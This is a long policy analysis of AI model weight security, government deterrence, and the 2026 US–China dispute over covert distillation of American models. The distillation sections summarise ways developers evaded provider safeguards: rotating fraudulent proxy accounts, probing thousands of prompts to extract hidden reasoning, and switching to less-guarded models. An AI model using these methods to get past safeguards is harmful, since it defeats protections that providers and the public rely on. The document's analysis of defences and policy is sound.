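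Outside estimates are similar but disagree about whether the leading AI companies have already reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at about that level. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years through private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is correct, because companies do not publish their security levels.

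Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and governments. They disclose that their recommendations could increase the firm's business, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Their financial interest is a reason to be cautious about how much testing they recommend. Their view that SL5 needs government help has better support, since RAND reached the same conclusion in 2024 after consulting a wider group. The specification for SL5 is also unfinished, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version.

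Voluntary policies are also easy to change. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The index found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The grades cover safety policy in general, so they do not measure how well each company guards its weights. But without independent audits, the public also has to rely on a company's own account of its security. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

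A company acting alone can therefore probably stop most criminals and make theft harder for a dishonest employee. With a few more years of investment, it might stop a foreign intelligence service's routine operations. There is little reason to think it could stop a leading intelligence service that had made stealing the company's weights a top priority.

### Why no known theft proves little

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. It also noted that intruders had breached other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

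Two earlier leaks come close to being exceptions. A language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts these as one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Both companies had already shared the models with outsiders, so nobody had to break into a closely guarded data centre to leak them.

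*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two other lapses. In 2023, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the same day that Anthropic launched its restricted release of the model. Being able to use a model is not the same as having its weights, but the group got in through a supplier, which RAND lists as one route for stealing weights.

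The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice a theft, or may prefer not to tell its customers and investors. A government behind a theft has no reason to announce it and can run the model on its own computers. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

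The lack of public reports that a leading model has been stolen is better evidence about criminals than about spies. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that spies have stolen a leading model, and a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public. The lack of reports should lower the first estimate only to about 26 per cent. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or post them online, so its theft might have a 90 per cent chance of becoming public. In that case, an initial estimate of 30 per cent for criminals should fall to about 4 per cent. The lack of reports therefore gives AI companies some reason for confidence in their defences against gangs, but very little for confidence in their defences against intelligence services.

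### Why a company spends too little

A company might reasonably decide not to buy better security even if it were available. Suppose that spending $1 billion would cut the chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the improvement is worth $0.4 billion to the company (0.04 × $10 billion), which is $0.6 billion less than it would spend. The company has no commercial reason to buy the improvement unless a theft would cost it more than $25 billion. But if a theft would cost the country $100 billion, the improvement is worth $4 billion to the country.

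The company's loss from a theft differs from the total loss because other people suffer much of the harm. The company may keep most of its customers, particularly if the thief works for a country where the company does no business. But a foreign military might use the stolen model, or criminals might remove its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. Theft of such a model's weights could expose millions of computers whose owners are not Anthropic customers.

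These figures are illustrative, and the real losses could be much smaller. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download, so a thief may gain only a few months. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that if running a model becomes far more expensive than training it, stolen weights will save the thief only a small part of the total cost. He would still have to pay for the computers to run the model. That would reduce the thief's prize, B, even if security did not improve. The running cost would matter less to a spy agency that wanted the model for a few valuable tasks, such as finding ways into enemy networks, than to a company hoping to serve millions of customers.

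The argument also doesn't justify unlimited spending. If another $1 billion reduced the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the reduction would be worth $50 million to the company and $500 million to the country. The spending would make sense for the country only if it expected a theft to cost more than $200 billion. The case for SL5 depends on the belief that weights are that valuable, or soon will be.

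Competition makes underinvestment worse. Strict security costs money and slows research, because people wait for approvals, share less and can't always use the tools they like. A company that accepts these delays alone may fall behind its competitors. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models and that real assurance would require SL5. Yet it advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure the company to hurry.

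### What governments could add to the defence

As well as punishing thieves, governments could help companies with denial. Gekker and colleagues propose both, including a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies, but most of their suggestions for cooperation concern defence.

Information is probably the cheapest help a government can give. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. If an agency knows that a foreign service is recruiting at a particular company or has found a flaw in a certain router, a warning could save the company months of searching. American companies complained about the lack of such warnings long before the current AI companies existed. Sharing a warning may reveal how the agency learned of the threat, so the agency will want to tell only a few people with security clearances, who may not be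 allowed to tell their colleagues why they are replacing the routers. Government hackers could also test a company's defences with methods that private testers do not have.

Governments could run background checks on employees with access to the weights, comparing each person's history with intelligence files that no employer can see. These checks intrude considerably on privacy, because a serious one covers someone's finances, relationships and foreign contacts, and may continue for as long as they have the job. The records of these checks also attract spies. Those stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management before 2015 included millions of background investigations. Many AI researchers working in America are foreign citizens, and a check that treated family abroad as a warning sign could drive away people the companies need. Checking only the small group who can copy weights would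 limit the harm, which is another reason to keep that group small.

Shared funding addresses the underinvestment. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $0.6 billion would make it worthwhile for the company to buy protection worth $4 billion to the country. The government could also offer tax relief or promise to buy AI services only from companies that reach a certain security level. One objection is that taxpayers would be protecting the property of very rich companies, which might spend less of their own money in the hope of a larger subsidy. A government would also need a way to check that the money had bought better security, and there is currently no public measure of a company's security level.

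Binding standards would make companies pay for more of their own security. If every competitor had to meet the same standard, complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, although developers in countries without the rule would still have an advantage. Some duties already exist, and METR (2025) marks in an annotated safety and security framework which provisions come from the European Union's Code of Practice and which from California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of advanced AI. Gekker and colleagues want standards with measurable requirements, such as how quickly a monitoring system must detect an intrusion. They also warn that rigid checklists become obsolete as attackers change their methods. A company held to an outdated rule may spend its security budget on passing the audit.

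For SL5, some of the work might have to move to sites that a government runs or protects. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets. Such sites have armed protection, staff trained to catch spies, and legal powers that a company can't buy. They are still vulnerable to theft, since RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security include several American intelligence agencies. Long approval procedures could also slow research when companies replace their models every few months.

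Dependence on government sites would increase the state's control over the companies. The government already has considerable power over them. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. If the government also controlled the buildings and who could enter them, it could stop a company's work more easily, or demand uses of a model that the company would otherwise refuse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine the more extreme case of a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. They think centralisation would help limit the spread of dangerous capabilities but carry a high risk of war and of an authoritarian seizure of power. A secure data centre that private companies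 rent need not lead to such a project, but it would make one easier to set up.

One compromise is to prepare for SL5 without requiring it yet. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, staff procedures and buildings, so that the United States could protect AI systems from the most capable states if that became strategically important. The long lead time is a good argument for this. If SL5 takes five years, a government that waits until a model is obviously a top-priority target for theft will be unable to protect it in time. The money may be wasted if stolen weights lose their value, but research into secure hardware would cost much less than moving every leading company to a guarded site.

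Even perfect protection of the weights would leave the company's research secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, and that a spy may be able to learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A limit on data transfers of 10 gigabytes a day would not stop an engineer from describing a training method to someone.

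## Company defences and government threats against distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy much of what a model can do by training on its answers, without access to its weights. In 2026 American AI companies accused several Chinese developers of doing this covertly. The companies banned accounts and changed their products, while the US government threatened sanctions. The dispute is the fullest public test so far of whether company defences and government punishment can protect AI models.

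### Anthropic's accusation in February

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google complained of similar campaigns the same month.

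Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. These services open accounts under false names, spread their customers' requests across them, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones.

Banning accounts one at a time does little against such a service. If, for illustration, each account cost $20 to open, all 24,000 would have cost $480,000. By comparison, *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

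Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same users and helped confirm the findings.

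Distillation is probably easier to attribute than a single break-in, because the copier has to query the model repeatedly and tends to ask for whatever its own product needs. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders mostly have to trust them.

### How providers detect and block distillation

A single distillation request can look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any office worker might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Providers therefore train classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically, to detect high volume, repetition and a focus on skills that are valuable for training. They also look for signs that supposedly separate customers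 are working together.

When Anthropic is confident that a request belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the request and bans the account. Because the proxy services replace banned accounts quickly, it now tries to trace whole groups of accounts to one organisation before acting against them. It can also require users it suspects to prove their identity.

Besides blocking requests, which lowers an attacker's chance of success, a provider can make its answers less useful to a copier. Leading models work through a hard problem step by step before they answer, and a developer who obtains that working can train a new model to reason in the same way. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full working. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a further change in the Fable 5.1 model that stops new accounts from editing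 earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to trick Claude into revealing the hidden working.

These measures also affect honest customers, who may have to show identity documents or do without a full explanation of an answer. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in September three US security agencies advised AI companies to take the more drastic step of subtly altering their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and might never find out.

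No provider can rule out distillation while it sells access to a model. Any customer can turn the model's answers into training data, as *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) points out in arguing against a ban on the technique. Defences can only make copying slower, more expensive or less rewarding.

Company defences would work better if providers shared more information, since a copier banned by one company can go to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have cooperated to some extent through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in the American law and policy journal *Just Security*, cites a report that uncertainty about the rules has limited what the companies share. The article calls on the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission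 to declare narrow sharing about distillation lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. The government could do this without accusing or punishing anyone.

### From a memorandum to a threat of sanctions

On 23 April the White House released a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, head of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop good practices with them. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. Only this last promise concerned punishment, and it did not commit the government to any particular penalty.

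The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue of distillation abroad and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a more specific measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign developers had carried out distillation campaigns and which proxy services had helped them. The government would publish their names. The committee that controls the Entity List would vote on adding them, and the president could freeze their American assets.

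The Just Security article defends this discretion. If the president can choose whether to impose a penalty, he can offer to withhold it from a developer that stops. Obama had that choice in 2015, when he held back sanctions after Xi's pledge on commercial hacking. But a developer may expect the president never to act. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

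The administration became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. K3 came close to the best American models at a lower price. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, and of using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

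Bessent made the threat explicit on 23 July, when he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. That contradicts the idea that copying explains K3's success, but it could be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on some of Claude's answers. Fable had come out only in June, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks at most to use its answers before releasing K3. Anthropic's September report does not establish whether copying explains K3's success. According to the report, Moonshot sent the vast majority of one large batch of requests to Opus, a less advanced line of Claude models. The only attempt to distil Fable that the report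 describes was by Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

The threat was also less precise than the one that produced the 2015 pledge, because Bessent set no deadline and did not explain when distillation becomes theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* interprets the administration as accepting small-scale or authorised distillation but objecting to industrial campaigns that use fraudulent accounts, evade detection or break a provider's terms. That could still leave a developer unsure how much covert copying Washington would consider industrial.

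American officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published their own accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and threatened "resolute countermeasures"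 if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

### No known penalty for distillation

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the United States had punished any developer for distillation. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's July threat. The Treasury sanctioned five entities linked to a former Google engineer in October, but that case concerned stolen trade secrets.

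On 23 November, news broke that the Commerce Department was adding Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to the Entity List, again for a reason other than distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* attributes the listing to concern that the company was diverting advanced AI chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

The Megaspeed case suggests a weakness in Bessent's threat. He complained that the Treasury and several other departments had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Bessent had a reason to blame a colleague, since officials were arguing over why the listing had taken so long. But if his account is right, the Commerce Department can delay any listing he threatens. He has more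 control over financial sanctions, which he also mentioned.

Zhipu, one of the accused developers, was already on the Entity List. The Federal Register (2025) notice of 16 January 2025 names it and several affiliates. *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), from BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers the list, says they were added for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Distillation was not the reason. In Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, Zhipu claimed to have all the core technology it needed and predicted no significant effect on its business.

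Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude during 17 days in June and July 2026, and that it rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day operation to collect Claude's reasoning. If this is true, the Entity List did not stop Zhipu from building new models or from using American models to do so.

Because Zhipu is already listed, Washington can no longer deter it by threatening to list it, though it could still freeze the company's assets or punish its suppliers. The listing may even have made distillation more attractive, since a developer that cannot legally buy the best American chips has more reason to look for ways to improve its models that need less computing power. Zhipu's case does not prove that a threat to list a developer for distillation would fail, because nobody had offered Zhipu a way to avoid its listing by not distilling Claude.

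Developers not on the list have more to lose, though perhaps less than Bessent implied. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an earlier article by the same author, explains that a listing alone does not stop a company from renting American chips in foreign data centres. Some Chinese companies have also set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The Commerce Department had a rule that automatically covered majority-owned subsidiaries, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China.

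### Whether the safeguards reduced copying

In its September report, Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges to five Chinese developers, compared with 16 million in February. It also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no count for either.

| Developer | February count | September count | Period of September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
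| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | None given |

The totals do not show a twelvefold increase in distillation. They cover different developers, and Anthropic gave no dates for the February counts. Anthropic had also improved its detection, so it may have found campaigns in the summer that it would have missed in the winter. Even within the September report, the figures are hard to compare because DeepSeek's covers two weeks and Alibaba's covers three months.

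The activity also changed. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved Claude's replies for training. Moonshot also showed the replies to customers, who thought they came from Kimi, so the same exchange could serve a customer and provide training data. Other developers used Claude to grade answers or clean up data they had already collected.

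The figures for Alibaba allow a better comparison. In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). That is about 640,000 a day. The September report counts 151 million from May to July. Even if all of the earlier exchanges took place in May and early June, at least 122 million would have come in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba sped up after the accusation, or Anthropic later discovered accounts it had missed. Neither explanation suggests that the accusation deterred Alibaba in those weeks. Bessent's threat came at the end of July, so these figures cannot show whether it had any effect.

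The number of requests is a poor measure of how well defences work. If a provider hides its model's reasoning, a copier may need to send more requests to learn the same amount. The total can also include failed attempts. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests to find the few that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Zhipu's behaviour is more informative. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's skill in cybersecurity but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The safeguards protected Fable, but the campaign continued against other models. Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, but it also admits that one of its older models was easier to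 copy.

In November the first reports suggested that the safeguards were slowing Chinese developers' releases. Zhipu missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. An unnamed person quoted in a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Another unnamed source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

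Two people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one of them gave the safeguards as a reason. The model was supposed to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November, and a project that large can run late for many reasons. Moonshot had released its last three major models six months apart, most recently in July, so its next was not due until about January 2027. A slower pace of work there had not yet caused it to miss a release.

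The source on Moonshot added that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If so, part of the benefit to Anthropic and OpenAI came at the expense of their competitors. Moonshot would still lose something if Google's and Meta's models were less useful for distillation, but the safeguards would slow Chinese developers much more if every leading American company had equally good ones.

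How much a delay matters depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, and people close to the dispute disagree about that. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, data and model design. Fedasiuk likewise attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American developers in January 2025, mainly to a change in training methods. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

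### The chip rule of 19 November

Uren had complained in May that the White House memorandum did not mention export controls on chips, which he considered the government's most effective tool. Developers need chips to train a model on the answers they collect, so having fewer chips also makes distillation less useful. He suggested that the timing of a planned meeting between Trump and Xi may explain the omission.

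A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November tightened those controls. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Reuters puts the threshold for these data centres at roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for certain American-related parties.

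The rule is deterrence by denial carried out by a government. It is meant to keep Chinese developers from training powerful models by any method, so it would still serve its purpose if they all gave up distillation. It applies to companies because of where they are headquartered, so officials do not have to prove that a company copied anything. It also gives developers no new incentive to stop distilling Claude, because stopping would not exempt them.

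The administration announced the rule on 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen at which Trump and Xi were likely to meet. It was evidently willing to restrict chips at a diplomatically awkward moment, but it had still not punished anyone for distillation. A general rule may have been easier to adopt because officials did not need to accuse a particular company or produce evidence against it.

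The rule and the company safeguards could both delay Chinese models, though probably at different times. GLM-5.5 was already late a week after the rule took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so they had not yet had to cut anyone off. Most of the delay up to that point must therefore have had other causes, such as the safeguards, earlier chip shortages or technical trouble. The rule better explains the delays predicted for 2027. One of Reuters' sources thought it could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter or later.

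Moonshot depends more on rented computers abroad. According to a person who knows its operations, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to all its overseas computers. It may keep some access, because the Commerce Department will consider licences individually and Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, separates the effects another way, by stage of training. He told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. A shortage of computing power has more effect on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. On this view, the safeguards should delay updates to existing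 models, while the chip rule should delay new flagships. GLM-5.5 does not fit neatly, because it is a flagship and the source blamed the safeguards. But new flagships need post-training too.

The rule could also weaken American influence in the long run. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but he thinks the change could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

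### The argument over punishing developers

The earlier of the two Just Security articles by the same author argues that company defences cannot change the incentives, because developers gain a lot from distillation and suffer almost nothing when a provider catches them. IAPS makes the same argument and notes that the developers presumably knew they were breaking the rules and went ahead anyway.

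The Just Security article proposes penalties in three stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then use emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from renting computers to the three developers for training, and to freeze the assets of responsible executives and proxy services. If the developers still did not stop, the government would cut them off from the American financial system. At each stage, the government would tell the developers how to get the penalties lifted, such as by closing their networks of fake accounts.

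Events since then have partly contradicted the claim about incentives. Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable without any new penalty, because the safeguards made copying it unrewarding. But it then copied something else, so the general incentive to distil remained. Punishment has an advantage here because it could apply to the copying of any American model, while each provider's defences protect only its own models.

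Uren doubts that threats will stop distillation either. He thinks the April measures are reasonable and will make some difference, but he compares them with twenty years of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He expects Chinese developers to work hard to get around whatever the government does because AI is so valuable. His prediction is about weak measures, however, and the government has not yet imposed a penalty for distillation that would show how developers respond.

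In one small sign that the pressure has made them more careful, Chinese developers have in recent months asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins, one person told Reuters. They may want to comply, or they may want official approval for what they already do. Unlike spy agencies, developers can also lose customers. Anthropic says that the requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included data from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army, a municipal police force and a Russian defence agency. Even without American sanctions, the two developers could lose business in China over the news that customers' data went to an American company.

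Critics also object to the evidence. The most detailed public accusations come from American AI companies, which compete with the developers they accuse and would benefit from sanctions against them. A mistaken or self-serving accusation is more dangerous because the Entity List has a low standard of evidence. Fujian Jinhua lost its American suppliers under that standard years before its acquittal. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry accuses Washington of using its security agencies to support private commercial interests.

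The government could answer this with its own investigation. The House bill would require the government to assess how each developer carried out its campaign and how much distillation contributed to its models. The Just Security author, who supports sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer. Kratsios gave no evidence for his claim about K3, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claim came from American intelligence or from Anthropic.

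Sanctions would also enforce rules that private companies wrote. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. Breaking such terms would normally lead to a closed account or a lawsuit. Trade-secret laws may not help, because it is unclear whether answers sent to customers can count as secrets. IAPS's follow-up memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks*, suggests that Congress amend the bill so that the developers it covers count as having taken part in trade-secret theft. That would make sanctions easier to impose, but it would settle by law whether those developers took part in such theft, which they dispute.

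Fedasiuk proposes punishing fraud instead of distillation. Using a stolen credit card or somebody else's login is wrong whatever the terms of service say, and a government can condemn it without condemning a technique that American companies also use. This approach would cover much of what Anthropic describes, but it would be harder to apply to SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of Claude's conversations from data vendors. The vendors may have obtained those records dishonestly, but a prosecutor or sanctions official would need to show that SenseTime knew this.

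American AI companies can also be accused of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on material from the internet, often without asking or paying the people who made it. The Just Security article replies that copyright owners can sue those companies in American courts, while Chinese developers are largely out of reach. It also argues that the case for sanctions rests on keeping advanced AI from China's armed forces, so it does not depend on how well American companies have behaved. But that argument applies to any powerful Chinese model, including one built entirely with original research. For sanctions to persuade developers to stop distilling, the government also has to spare those that stop.

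## Whether a threat to punish weight theft can be credible

Washington has aimed its threats over distillation at developers, which have customers and suppliers to lose, unlike an intelligence service that copies a model's weights. A threat can deter such a service only if the service expects the company to notice and report the theft, and the government to identify the culprit and impose a penalty that outweighs the value of the weights.

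### How large the penalty has to be

The attacker's expected gain, p × B − C − q × S, gives a rough idea of the penalty required. Suppose a state values the weights at $10 billion (B), has a 20 per cent chance of copying them (p), and would spend $200 million on the attempt (C). If it did not fear punishment, it would expect to gain $2 billion − $200 million = $1.8 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment (q), the penalty (S) would have to exceed $18 billion to outweigh that gain.

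If the company's defences halve the chance of success, the expected gain before punishment falls to 100 − 20 = 80, and the penalty need only exceed 800. A government that can credibly threaten a penalty of 1,000 would therefore deter the state with these defences in place but not without them. That threat also means the company has to reduce the chance of success only to 12 per cent to deter the state, rather than to the 2 per cent needed without government help.

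| Chance that the theft succeeds | Penalty needed at a 10% chance of punishment | Penalty needed at a 20% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 900 |
| 10% | 800 | 400 |
| 5% | 300 | 150 |

The company also influences the chance of punishment. The 10 per cent could come from a 50 per cent chance that the company notices the theft, a 50 per cent chance that it tells the government, an 80 per cent chance that investigators identify the state, and a 50 per cent chance that the government acts (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the state were certain that the company would report every theft it noticed, the chance of punishment would double to 20 per cent. That would halve the necessary penalty without the company spending anything on keeping thieves out.

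A government cannot always make up for a weak threat by threatening something worse. Severe penalties are harder to believe because they do more harm to the country imposing them and make retaliation more likely. If the attacking state thinks Washington would be half as likely to impose a penalty of 1,800 as a milder one, the chance of punishment drops to 5 per cent and the penalty has to exceed 3,600 to deter the theft. Better defences avoid some of this problem because a smaller penalty is then enough.

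These figures assume that leaving the weights alone is worth zero to the state. If the state feared losing a race to build advanced AI and valued falling behind at −100, the penalty in the original example would have to exceed 2,800.

### Why theft of a copy is hard to punish

Stealing a model's weights leaves the company's own copy in place, so the company may learn of the theft only from an odd log entry or a tip from an intelligence agency. If the thief gives the model to a commercial developer, researchers might recognise it by comparing its answers with the original's. If a spy agency runs the model on its own computers, outsiders have no answers to compare.

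The government also has little to bargain for once the theft is complete. When a state seizes a ship or a hostage, other governments can impose sanctions and offer to lift them in exchange for its return. A state can promise to delete stolen weights, but no inspector could confirm that it had kept no other copy. Punishment can then only discourage the next theft, while it immediately harms the government's other interests, for example by disrupting a trade negotiation. The thief can foresee that Washington will be tempted not to punish the theft.

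Governments also commonly tolerate espionage. They practise it abroad even though they outlaw it at home, and international law does not generally ban it. When Soviet spies obtained American atomic secrets in the 1940s, the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for their part in the spying, but the Soviet Union kept what it had learned. Obama and Xi's 2015 pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. A ministry that copied weights for its own hackers would not have broken it, even if the weights later helped a Chinese developer.

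Washington could argue that stolen weights differ from stolen aircraft designs because a thief with suitable computers can use the weights the same day, whereas he would still have to build the aircraft. That is a reasonable case for a harsher response, but other governments may ask whether American agencies would pass up a chance to copy a leading Chinese model.

### Why the company may keep quiet

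A company that discovers a theft has several reasons not to mention it. Its share price may fall, or its next investors may offer less. Shareholders could sue if it exaggerated its security, and customers might wonder whether their data is safe. It might also expect the government to demand more control over its buildings and staff.

Reporting a theft largely benefits others, as does a company's spending on security. Suppose disclosure would cost the victim $2 billion in lost business, and the punishment that followed would prevent later thefts that would cost the whole industry $5 billion. If the victim received only $1 billion of that benefit, it would do better to stay silent, even though the industry as a whole would be worse off.

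A company that reports a theft privately to the FBI avoids much of the embarrassment, and the government could use the information without publishing it. But public punishment tends to expose the victim eventually, as when the 2014 indictment of Chinese army officers named Westinghouse, US Steel and others.

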